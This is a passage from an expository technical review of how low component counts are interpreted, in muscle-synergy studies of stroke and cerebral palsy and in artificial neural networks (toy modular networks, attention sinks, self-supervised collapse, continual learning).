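Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. The raw signal swings above and below zero, so researchers take its absolute value and smooth out the fast changes. This gives an activation matrix with one row per moment in time and one column per muscle. NMF suits these data because muscles can only pull, so their activation is never negative. Each component is a muscle synergy, a group of muscles with fixed relative strengths, and the amounts in W show when the group is active.

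Many researchers think that synergies reflect how the nervous system controls muscles. On this hypothesis, circuits in the spinal cord each activate one group of muscles, and the brain produces movements by combining a few of these groups instead of commanding every muscle separately. Some papers call synergies "motor modules", but factorising muscle activity does not show that a synergy is a module in the strict sense, because it does not test what happens when a synergy is disabled.

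### Merged synergies after stroke

In *Merging of Healthy Motor Modules Predicts Reduced Locomotor Performance and Muscle Coordination*, Clark, Ting and colleagues (2010) compared 55 people who had weakness on one side after a stroke with 20 healthy adults. They recorded the activity of eight muscles in each leg as participants walked on a treadmill. For each leg, they added synergies until the VAF reached 90% for every muscle and for each of six parts of the step cycle, or until another synergy barely improved the lowest of these values.

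Healthy legs needed 3.6 or 3.7 synergies on average, stroke survivors' unaffected legs 3.5, and their affected legs 2.7. The groups overlapped, with 36% of affected legs and 37.5% of healthy ones needing three synergies, so a count of three does little to show whether an individual's leg is affected. A count of two is more informative, since it occurred in 45% of affected legs and only 2.5% of healthy ones.

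The stroke survivors normally walked at less than half the speed of the healthy group, which might have lowered their synergy counts. Clark and colleagues reply that each person's unaffected leg needed more synergies than the affected one at the same speed. This comparison controls well for speed, but the two legs of someone with a limp do not do the same work.

Each of the four healthy synergies had a different function. Hip and knee extensors supported the body as weight shifted onto the foot, calf muscles pushed the body forward, muscles at the front of the shin and thigh helped the foot clear the ground, and the hamstrings slowed the swinging leg. In affected legs with only two synergies, one activated nearly all the muscles while the foot was on the ground, and the other was active mainly during the swing.

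To find out why some legs had fewer synergies, Clark and colleagues fitted four to every leg, including those that needed fewer. The muscle groups in the two-synergy legs closely resembled the healthy ones, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97, but their timing had changed. The activity of the extensor and calf synergies had a correlation of 0.73, compared with −0.06 in healthy legs. For the extensors and hamstrings, it was 0.82, compared with 0.31. NMF can represent two patterns that always occur in the same proportion as one component, so a count can fall because a person can no longer use two muscle groups independently, even if both groups still exist.

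The evidence that the muscle groups survive is weaker than these correlations suggest. NMF can have a unique solution for two synergies only if each is sometimes active without the other. The more closely their timing matches, the less the recordings determine how to divide the muscles between them.

People with more synergies in the affected leg tended to walk faster (a rank correlation of 0.50) and could increase their speed more (0.47). Their steps and forward push were also somewhat more even. Which synergies merge may also matter. Among people with three synergies, eight had merged the extensors with the calf muscles, and their affected legs contributed little to forward push, with an average ratio of 0.27. Four had merged the extensors with the hamstrings instead, and they averaged 0.52. This difference was not statistically significant, and the review *Using a Module-Based Analysis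 Framework for Investigating Muscle Coordination during Walking* reports reduced push in both groups.

*Modular organization across changing task demands in healthy and poststroke gait* describes earlier work in which training that improved people's walking also improved the number and quality of their synergies.

### Synergies that split

Brain damage can also increase the number of synergies. Cheung, Turolla and colleagues (2012), in *Muscle synergy patterns as physiological markers of motor cortical damage*, recorded 10 to 16 muscles in each arm of 31 stroke survivors while they reached for targets or did similar tasks. For each arm, the researchers counted the fewest synergies that explained 80% of the variance on movements held out from the fit. They measured impairment separately with the Fugl-Meyer assessment, an examination that scores the arm out of 66.

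One mildly impaired patient, with a score of 50, had seven synergies in each arm, and the matching pairs had an average similarity of 0.93. The affected arm still moved much worse than the other, so a normal count does not rule out impairment. Cheung and colleagues attribute the problem to faulty activation of intact synergies.

In a severely impaired patient, with a score of 29, the affected arm had four synergies and the unaffected arm had six. Combinations of two or three synergies from the unaffected arm reproduced each of the four with an average similarity of 0.92. Matching single synergies gave only 0.78, and a control that merged randomly chosen synergies gave 0.81. The control matters because unrelated non-negative patterns often look fairly similar. Across all patients, those with more merging tended to have lower Fugl-Meyer scores (correlation −0.51), but merging had no clear relation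 to the time since the stroke.

In 18 of the 31 patients, Cheung and colleagues found that some synergies in the affected arm looked like fragments of a single synergy in the other arm. They call this splitting fractionation. Among these patients, the share of synergies that were fragments increased with the time since the stroke (correlation 0.66). In one patient, recorded more than 37 years after the stroke, five of six synergies seemed to be fragments of two. Splitting may help people compensate for lost movement, but the study did not test this. NMF components also split when *k* increases, so a higher count could be a cause of apparent fragments as well as a result of them.

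Merging synergies lowers the count and splitting them tends to raise it, and both can happen in the same arm. If two synergies merge and another splits in two, the count stays the same although the organisation has changed. Synergies can also differ from healthy ones without merging or splitting. The review *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* cites work by Roh and colleagues that found this in severely impaired stroke survivors who pushed against a fixed object.

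### VAF1 as a clinical index

*Muscle synergies and complexity of neuromuscular control during gait in cerebral palsy* (Steele, Rozumalski and Schwartz, 2015) used VAF1 to avoid choosing a number of synergies. Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder caused by a brain injury near birth. The study analysed clinical recordings of 549 people with the condition and 84 without it, using five leg muscles and one randomly chosen step cycle per person.

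One synergy accounted for 84.2% of muscle activity in people with cerebral palsy and 74.6% in the others. Steele and colleagues converted VAF1 into an index called walk-DMC:

walk-DMC = 100 + 10 × ((1 − VAF1) − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of 1 − VAF1 in unimpaired people, about 0.254 and 0.070. The average unimpaired score is therefore 100, and each standard deviation equals 10 points. A VAF1 of 84.2% leaves 15.8% unexplained, which is 1.4 standard deviations below the unimpaired mean and gives a score of about 86.

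The index was lower in people with more severe impairment. It averaged 89.2 in people with one side of the body affected and 81.4 in those with all four limbs affected. People with cerebral palsy who could walk without limitations averaged 92.4, while the group with the most severe limitations on a standard scale of movement averaged 79.2.

The index is less precise for individuals than for groups. An unimpaired person's VAF1 varied between step cycles with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, or about 6 points on the index. The gap between unimpaired people and the mildest group was only 7.6 points. A single stride also will not show a child's full repertoire of synergies if they change from stride to stride, as Kim, Bulea and Damiano (2018) point out in *Children with cerebral palsy have greater stride-to-stride variability of muscle synergies*.

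VAF1 may also be high for reasons unrelated to coordination. Steele and colleagues did not centre the recordings, so steady background activity in several muscles would raise VAF1. It also correlated slightly more strongly with strength (0.49) than with the ability to move joints separately (0.44). But weakness alone probably does not explain the result. The editorial *Motor Control of Gait and the Underlying Neural Network in Pediatric Neurology* introduces a study by Goudriaan and colleagues, who found that muscle weakness without a neural cause had only a limited influence on the complexity of control.

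A low synergy count may arise differently in stroke and cerebral palsy. Stroke survivors often walked normally for decades before their injury, so synergies that were once separate could merge. People with cerebral palsy learned to walk after their injury, and their synergies may never have separated.

### Recent studies of the arm

Researchers still use the synergy count to study stroke. In *sEMG-Based Muscle Synergy Analysis and Functional Driving Ratio for Quantitative Assessment*, a study of robot-assisted arm movements, healthy people consistently had three synergies at 90% VAF and stroke patients had fewer. Patients with poor arm function had fewer synergies than those with better function, and the difference was significant when they traced a rectangle. *Characterizing Healthy & Post-Stroke Neuromotor Behavior During 6D Upper-Limb Isometric Gaming* (2026) also treats a low count as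 a possible sign of impairment, but notes that the neural basis of synergies is still disputed.

Other researchers are replacing NMF with autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. *The trade-off between maximizing reconstruction and physiological interpretation of muscle synergies* uses one with a single hidden layer of four or six units. The weights from each hidden unit to the output form a synergy, and the unit's activation is how strongly that synergy is used. The synergies have to be non-negative, but with some activation functions the activations can be negative. An autoencoder could then fit the recordings more closely by subtracting one synergy from another, which is hard to interpret as a command to muscles. The researcher again chooses the number of synergies, so this method does not determine how many a person has.

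### Joint mechanics as an alternative explanation

Muscle activity can be low-dimensional even if the nervous system controls every muscle separately. Jason Kutch and Francisco Valero-Cuevas argued in 2012 that the mechanics of a limb can produce this result. Muscles cross joints, so their lengths depend on the joint angles. If a leg moves only slightly at three hinge joints, the three changes in joint angle determine the length changes of all eight recorded muscles. If each muscle has its own reflex that resists stretching, the muscles' activity will follow a few shared patterns, and NMF will find synergies even though no neural circuit groups the muscles together.

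This objection can apply to healthy synergies or to the difference between healthy and impaired people. Applied to the difference, it would mean that impaired people have fewer synergies because they move abnormally. Two studies are evidence against this explanation. *Synergies are minimally affected during emulation of cerebral palsy gait patterns* (Spomer, Yan and colleagues, 2022) found that imitating the way people with cerebral palsy walk changed synergies very little. *Motor modules are largely unaffected by pathological walking biomechanics* reached a similar conclusion from 27 simulations, using analyses of 43 muscles per leg and of the eight that experimenters usually record.

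Neither result shows that healthy synergies originate in the nervous system. A body that constrains normal and abnormal walking in similar ways would produce similar synergies in both. An and colleagues found that four factors explained 94.7% of the variance in 14 leg muscles during simulated walking under their policy, although the policy needed more components than the variance suggested.

Simulations can also show how neural changes might cause merging. *A Pathological Condition Affects Motor Modules in a Bipedal Locomotion Model* simulated a stroke in a walking model whose controller had known modules, and the modules merged functionally. The paper suggests that they merged because the controller was adjusted to recover walking. If so, merged synergies may partly be an adaptation to damage, and separating them would not necessarily help.

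### Muscles, filters and counting rules

The number of synergies also depends on how researchers record and process the data:

| Study | Muscles recorded | Smoothing removes changes faster than | Rule for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 8 per leg | 4 Hz | 90% VAF for each muscle and part of the step |
| Cheung and colleagues | 10–16 per arm | 20 Hz | 80% of variance on held-out movements |
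| Steele and colleagues | 5 in one leg | 10 Hz | 90% VAF overall |

Stronger smoothing can make separate bursts of activity overlap, which makes them easier to reproduce with fewer synergies. *How to Decide the Number of Gait Cycles in Different Low-Pass Filters* (Chujo, Mori and colleagues, 2022) addresses how filtering affects the number of step cycles needed after stroke. Ebihara (2024), reporting on a single patient, also warns that researchers need to examine both the filter and the number of cycles they choose.

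Clark and colleagues found four synergies in healthy walking, while earlier studies found five. The fifth mainly involved back and hip muscles that Clark and colleagues did not record. They argue that recording more muscles would raise the counts but not remove the difference between healthy people and stroke survivors. This is plausible if the same muscles are recorded in everyone, but counts from studies that recorded different muscles would still not be comparable.

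The way researchers set up the factorisation can reverse a conclusion. In patients with incomplete spinal cord injury, Ivanenko and colleagues found the same five patterns as in healthy people, whereas a group that included Clark found fewer synergies in some patients. The patients may have differed, but Ivanenko and colleagues also looked for fixed timings and let the muscle groups vary, while Clark's group looked for fixed muscle groups and let the timings vary.

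No alternative algorithm removes these problems. *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis*, a survey of methods, concludes that none performs best on all data and that highly correlated synergies are hard to identify. This is a problem for studies of stroke, because synergies that are starting to merge are highly correlated. Matsui, Uno and Nojima (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of the population-level motor module*, also found a problem with comparing people. They simulated the common procedure of fitting NMF to each person and matching the results, and its estimate of the group's average synergies did not converge on the true values as they added more people. Averaging the muscle activity before factorising it gave a better estimate, but this removes the individual differences that a clinician wants to measure.

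### Whether synergies distinguish tasks

Synergies can have a high VAF without preserving the differences between movements, just as the single component that explained 90% of [[2, 1], [1, 2]] did not distinguish its two inputs.

In *Space-by-Time Modular Decomposition Effectively Describes Whole-Body Muscle Activity During Upright Reaching*, Hilt, Delis and colleagues (2018) chose the number of components by how well they distinguished tasks. Four healthy people each made 72 reaching movements, repeating each one 30 times, while electrodes recorded 30 muscles. The method extracts *P* patterns over time and *N* patterns across muscles, and describes each movement by *P* × *N* amounts, one for each pairing of a time pattern with a muscle pattern. A classifier then predicts from these amounts which movement was made. Random guessing would be correct 1.4% of the time.

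Hilt and colleagues added patterns until another one no longer significantly improved the classifier's accuracy. They tested each new pattern by shuffling its amounts between movements and checking whether accuracy fell. A few patterns carried nearly all the information about which movement a person had made. Because the tasks were so varied, this result also weakens the objection that synergies appear only because experiments use too few movements.

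Task discrimination is also limited, because a classifier can use information that the nervous system does not, like the motion and colour directions that Saha and colleagues removed with almost no effect.

In *Dissecting muscle synergies in the task space*, O'Reilly and Delis include the task when extracting synergies. They measure how much information pairs of muscles carry about a feature of the movement, such as its direction, and distinguish three cases. Two muscles may vary together regardless of the task, carry the same information about it, or jointly provide information about it that neither provides alone. As an example of the third case, suppose a movement goes left when both muscles are active or both are inactive, and right when only one is active. Neither muscle alone indicates the direction, but the two together determine it. NMF does not separate these cases because it does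 not use the direction of movement.

Testing only one behaviour can also hide impairment. Allen (2019) found that stroke survivors shared fewer synergies between walking and recovering their balance than healthy people did. Survivors who shared more synergies walked faster and took steps that were closer to normal. A person may lose the ability to reuse a synergy for another task, and counting synergies in walking alone would not show this.

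### Clinical measures and the limits of the comparison

Walking speed and Fugl-Meyer scores do not depend on the factorisation, so these studies can test whether low component counts accompany impairment. Studies of artificial networks usually have no such measure beyond performance on the training task, although Collins and colleagues compared component counts with errors on new images.

The clinical correlation of 0.5 is only moderate. It accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so people with the same number of components can differ greatly in how well they move. *Muscle Synergies and Clinical Outcome Measures Describe Different Factors of Upper Limb* also distinguishes what synergies measure from what clinical scales measure, so neither should replace the other.

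Healthy people provide a natural baseline for patients because they have much the same muscles and can perform the same movements. An artificial network has no such baseline unless researchers train similar networks on the same tasks. Muscle activity is also the nervous system's output, whereas most of the activation matrices discussed so far come from hidden layers. A person's brain might still distinguish two movements even if damaged pathways keep that distinction from reaching the muscles.

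Researchers can run a reconstruction test on an artificial network, but they can't easily replace a walking person's muscle activity with its four-synergy approximation. Clark and colleagues describe something similar in a simulated body, where healthy synergies controlled walking. A fifth synergy, for a hip muscle they hadn't recorded, helped start the leg's swing.

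## Telling a modular network from an impoverished one

A low component count can come from efficient reuse, from lost distinctions, or from some units having a larger scale than others. Four networks small enough to work out by hand show which of these cases give similar index values and which tests distinguish them.

### Four small networks

Each network has a layer of four units that serves two tasks, and one output for each task. Every input belongs to one task and has a strength of 1 or 2. The output for that task should equal the strength, and the other output should be zero.

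Each task produces one pattern of activity, which doubles when the strength doubles. The activation matrix therefore has four rows, two for each task. Without centring, the indices are as follows:

| Network | Pattern for task 1 | Pattern for task 2 | VAF1 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 50% | 2 |
| Shared-unit | (1, 1, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1, 1, −1)/√2 | 50% | 2 |
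| Collapsed | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 100% | 1 |
| Rescaled | (10, 10, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 99% | 1.02 |

The modular network uses a separate pair of units for each task, while the shared-unit network uses every unit for both. In the collapsed network, both tasks produce the same activity, so later layers can't respond differently to them. The rescaled network is the modular one with units 1 and 2 ten times as active and their output weights a tenth as large.

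Each pattern in the modular network has a squared length of 2 and appears at strengths 1 and 2, so it contributes 2 × (1² + 2²) = 10 to the squared size of the data. The two patterns are perpendicular, so the best single component captures 10 of the total 20, and the participation ratio is 20²/(10² + 10²) = 2. In the rescaled network, the contributions are 1,000 and 10, which gives a VAF1 of 1,000/1,010 and a participation ratio of 1,010²/(1,000² + 10²).

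The modular and shared-unit networks get the same score because one set of activations is a rotation of the other, and rotation leaves the singular values unchanged. Any other index calculated from the singular values would also give them equal scores. This example requires negative activations, because two non-negative patterns can be perpendicular only if they have no active units in common. But rectified networks can also get equal scores if each task has several patterns. Moving patterns from one task to the other changes which units the tasks share, but it only reorders the rows of the matrix, so the singular values stay the same.

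The rescaled network looks almost the same as the collapsed one, although it gives the same outputs as the modular network on every input. Exact rank would distinguish the rescaled network from the collapsed one here, but it is rarely informative for real activations. Centring does not help either. It lowers the participation ratio of the modular and shared-unit networks to 1.2, because most of the remaining variance comes from the difference between the two tasks.

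### Changing the scale without changing the output

The rescaling works for any rectified unit. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10, its activation grows tenfold, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. By choosing other factors, we could give the modular network any participation ratio between 1 and 2 without altering what it computes.

Training with a penalty on squared weights discourages such lopsided scaling, but language models also develop large differences in scale between tokens. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first token's activations typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They prove that one row this large is enough to make the whole matrix look one-dimensional. If *M* is the squared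 length of the first token's row and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows, VAF1 is at least *M*/(*M* + *R*). In a text of 1,000 tokens where the first row is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, VAF1 is at least 99.9%, however varied the other 999 rows are.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supported this explanation with an intervention in Llama 3 8B. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, an entropy measure of the singular values stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces low-dimensional activity to a layer that abruptly amplifies the first token. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving that token out of the matrix or scaling every row to the same length.

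The rescaled network needs a correction to its columns instead. One option is to multiply each unit's activations by the size of its outgoing weights before calculating the index. If each output in the modular network averages its task's two units, those units have output weights of 1/2. In the rescaled network, the output weights of units 1 and 2 are 1/20. Activations of 1 and 10 therefore both become 1/2, and the participation ratio of the rescaled network returns to 2. This correction uses only the weights into the next layer, so it can still overstate the importance of activity that has no effect on later layers.

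### Tests that separate the networks

The simplest test is to measure performance on every task. The modular, shared-unit and rescaled networks can do both tasks perfectly, but the collapsed network can't. It could still do the first task perfectly, so testing that task alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

The second test compares the dimension of the activity within each task with its dimension across all tasks. Within a task, each of the four networks uses one direction. Across both tasks, the collapsed network still uses one, while the other three use two. In the rescaled network, the participation ratio shows the second direction only if we first scale the activity from each task to the same total size.

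The dimension within a task can also reveal a loss that the pooled indices miss. Suppose the modular network responded identically to strengths 1 and 2. VAF1 would still be 50% and the participation ratio would still be 2, but the network's output could no longer depend on the strength. Subtracting each task's average would leave no activity, whereas it would leave one dimension per task in the original modular network.

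Researchers also measure the angle between the directions that two tasks use. The angle is 0° in the collapsed network and 90° in the others, but it too depends on the scale of each unit's activity. If unit 1 of the shared-unit network were ten times as active and its output weights a tenth as large, the angle would fall from 90° to 16° while the outputs stayed the same.

The third test is ablation. Disabling units 1 and 2 in the modular or rescaled network destroys performance on the first task and leaves the second intact. In the shared-unit network, disabling any two units halves the correct output on both tasks, but removing the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) destroys performance on only the first. Whether the shared-unit network is modular therefore depends on whether a module can be a subspace, as in the double dissociations that Saha and colleagues found, or has to be a set of units.

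The following table shows which pairs each test can tell apart:

| Test | Modular and shared-unit | Collapsed and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| VAF1 or participation ratio | Same | Almost the same |
| Performance on every task | Same | Different |
| Dimension within and across tasks, after equalising their size | Same | Different |
| Disabling chosen units | Different | Different |
| Disabling chosen directions | Same | Different |

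The difference between the modular and shared-unit networks matters in practice because ordinary training does little to favour separate units. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The connections became modular when the noise added to each unit grew with its activity. A penalty on squared activity multiplied by squared outgoing weights had the same effect without any noise. Noise of a constant size did not make the connections modular, and neither did a penalty on squared weights, which favours no particular set of axes.

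Noise that grows with activity can also serve as a test. When the modular network performs the first task, units 3 and 4 are silent, so the noise can't reach the second output. In the shared-unit network, the noise disturbs both outputs equally, because the second output stays at zero only while contributions from all four units cancel. Qian and colleagues found that, given enough training data, their modular networks made smaller errors under this noise than networks with the ordinary weight penalty. The amount of data needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of functions.

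### Dimensional collapse in self-supervised learning

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from data without labels, for instance by having to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. A network could meet this requirement by giving the same output for everything, so designers add something to the training to prevent this collapse. They often check for partial collapse with effective rank, the entropy measure described earlier, calculated from singular values instead of variances. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses effective rank as a main diagnostic alongside test accuracy.

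The training objective has a large effect on effective rank. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), networks trained only to match similar images stayed at low rank, on average over five runs. An explicit penalty against collapse kept the rank higher, except in one setting where another part of the objective outweighed it. *Learning to Compress* (2025) trained a language model to condense long texts into short lists of vectors. The vectors had around 10 effective dimensions out of 4,096 with one objective and around 100 with another.

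*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* argues that networks perform better on later tasks when they use more of the available space. But high rank doesn't guarantee good performance. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) describe a network that passed the usual checks but failed at its purpose. They divided 57,903 scientific papers into parts, such as the method, the result and the claims. The network received some parts of a paper and had to predict its own internal description of a missing part.

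The network's activations had an effective rank of 18 to 47 out of 128, and a linear classifier could identify a paper's field from them with 87.1% accuracy. But when Rabby and Auer used the network's predictions to search for the missing part among all the papers, the results were no better than chance. The search was easy, since averaging the input features of the visible parts, with no training, ranked the right paper first about 96% of the time.

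The type of part, such as method or result, accounted for 99.61% of the variance in the trained activations. The identity of the paper accounted for 0.39%, compared with 86.05% in the input features. The network's predictions for 4,000 different papers had an effective rank of 1.9, so they were almost identical.

A layer like this can have a healthy effective rank because effective rank is computed from singular values, where low-variance directions count for more than they do in variances. A direction with a ten-thousandth of another's variance has a hundredth of its singular value. Suppose two directions share 99.61% of the variance equally and the other 126 share the rest. The effective rank is about 15, but the participation ratio is 2.0. The participation ratio would have been a better warning here, although a harmless difference in scale would have lowered it in the same way.

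Effective rank and classification accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Rabby and Auer summed the activity for each part's entries instead of averaging it, the rank fell to 1.25 and the accuracy rose to 96.3%, while the search stayed at chance.

The training objective was the cause. The network's target came from a slowly updated copy of itself, so the error could reach zero if both produced the same fixed output for each type of part. Repairing the objective made the search almost perfect, and restoring only the original loss function reduced the score to about 2% of the maximum. It is less clear whether training removed the information about individual papers or the objective never required the network to learn it, since the rank was already low before training.

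Measuring dimension separately for each type of part would have revealed the problem in the predictions. LiDAR, a measure described in *IConE* (2026), is a step toward this. It compares variation between training examples with variation among altered versions of the same example, instead of pooling all the variance.

### Low dimension and modular architecture in continual learning

A network that learns tasks one after another has to retain what it needs for the earlier ones. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* compares modular and undivided networks, using about 3,050 small recurrent networks that learned two tasks in turn and then returned to the first. In each task, each of six plants had one position on a dial in summer and another in winter, separated by a fixed angle. The second task used new plants, and its angle was the same as the first task's, slightly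 different or very different.

The modular networks had two modules of 25 units, one for each task, and the undivided networks had 50 units. The researchers multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.001 to 2. In both architectures, small initial weights sharply reduced the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The researchers calculated this number from 12 inputs covering both tasks, so even the "high-dimensional" networks could have at most 11 dimensions after centring.

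The two architectures performed similarly when their initial weights were large. With small initial weights, both still learned each task almost perfectly, but the undivided networks did worse on the first task after learning a very different second one. This difference appeared only when the researchers tested the first task again. The component count and accuracy during learning would not have shown it, because the dimension fell in both architectures and both learned well.

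The modular networks' advantage comes largely from their design. Each module received inputs from only one task, and a module with no input stayed inactive because its units had no biases. Learning the second task could therefore change only four of the parameters that the first task depended on, all of them biases in the output layer. A variant that sent every input to both modules is a fairer test of modular structure, and its advantage was smaller.

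The result for the undivided networks is more informative, since nothing in their design protected the first task. They still performed that task well when their activity was high-dimensional, and less well when it was low-dimensional. Dimension may not be the cause, though, because the size of the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, as the paper acknowledges.

The evidence that the modular networks separated dissimilar tasks more than similar ones is harder to interpret. If each task activates only its own module, the angle between the two tasks' directions should be 90° however similar the tasks are. The measurement is also unclear, because the main text describes grouping the inputs by season and taking the largest angle, while the appendix describes grouping them by task and taking the smallest. The performance results therefore deserve more weight.

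Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, describe the same experiment, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

Performance tests can also mislead if they are too easy. In *Communication in modular robotic motor control*, Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to control two simulated arms that had to reach for targets and hold a position against small random forces. Controllers with two separate modules succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for undivided controllers with the same number of parameters. At the highest noise level, however, the undivided controllers seemed to recover. The noise grew with the strength of the muscle commands, so a controller could pass the holding test by doing very little. When the researchers strengthened the forces, this apparent recovery became fragile. They did not measure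 dimension in this comparison, but an impoverished network could pass a weak test in the same way.

### Falling rank in networks that stop learning

A network trained on many tasks in succession can become worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which performance on old tasks declines.

In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), several kinds of network learned 40 tasks in a row, each with five classes of small photographs. As performance declined, some units became duplicates of one another or stopped changing, and the effective rank of the activity fell. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that effective rank also fell as performance collapsed in a single network that learned several Atari games.

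Duplicate units also raise the modularity score Q, as Lange and colleagues found with dropout. A network that is losing its ability to learn could therefore have a low component count and a high Q, which someone might easily mistake for an efficient modular design.

Networks that lose the ability to learn do not always have low-rank activations. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews work by Lyle and colleagues, who found that the relation between rank and the ability to learn varied across settings. It also cites Lewandowski and colleagues, who constructed cases in which the rank of the activations was misleading. Low rank may be a symptom of only some kinds of failure.

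The changing inputs can also distort the measurement. In one experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of classes grew from 5 to 100, and the number of inactive units fell, although loss of plasticity should have raised it. One reason was that the test set became larger and more varied, which gave each unit more chances to activate. The paper therefore compares each measurement with that of a reset network. The same comparison makes sense for component counts, because new classes can raise the dimension even if the network is deteriorating.

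Most of this evidence comes from tasks that change abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity was less severe when tasks changed gradually. Papers also differ in what they mean by "effective rank". *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention* (2025) applies the term to the second derivatives of the error with respect to the last layer's weights, so its results do not describe the dimensionality of the network's activations.

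### When few dimensions are enough

Some studies link low dimension to good generalisation and others link it to lost capacity. They measured activity on different inputs and tested different abilities:

| Study | Inputs used to measure dimension | Ability tested | Low dimension went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Images from one class at a time | Sorting new images into the same classes | Better performance |
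| Ratzon and Barak | Digits and numbers to add | Drawing the results of new combinations | Better performance |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Tokens of text, layer by layer | Sorting texts with a linear classifier | Better performance |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Tokens of text, layer by layer | Predicting the next token | Worse performance |
| *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* | Twelve inputs from two tasks | Returning to an earlier task | Worse performance in undivided networks |
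| *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* | Images from a series of tasks | Learning further tasks | Worse performance |

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Collins and colleagues measured dimension within a class, while most studies of collapse measure dimension over all inputs. Rabby and Auer mention neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues documented in 2020. Late in the training of a classifier, the activity for each class shrinks towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. A network with ten classes then has nine dimensions over all inputs and none within a class. Losing the differences within a class does no harm if the network only has to name the class.

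Ratzon and Barak's result does not fit this explanation, because they measured dimension over many kinds of input. Their networks, however, needed only new combinations of the distinctions that training had already rewarded. Most of the evidence for lost capacity comes from networks that later had to do something else, such as learn another task or distinguish items that they could treat alike during training.

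The language-model experiments come closest to a direct comparison, since they test the same layers on both kinds of ability. Linear classifiers worked best on layers 25% to 75% of the way through the model, where the entropy was lowest. Next-token prediction kept improving through the final layers, where the entropy rose again. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that compression helps with classifying texts and that generating them needs more dimensions. This is plausible, but the low entropy came mainly from the first token, so it is weak evidence of how varied the other tokens were. The next-token test also favors the last layers, because it applies the model's final output weights to earlier ones.

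Low dimensionality is easiest to defend when the network's future tasks need only the distinctions it learned in training. A layer that maps every photograph of a dog to the same point still lets a classifier recognise dogs, but it can't be used to identify a particular dog.
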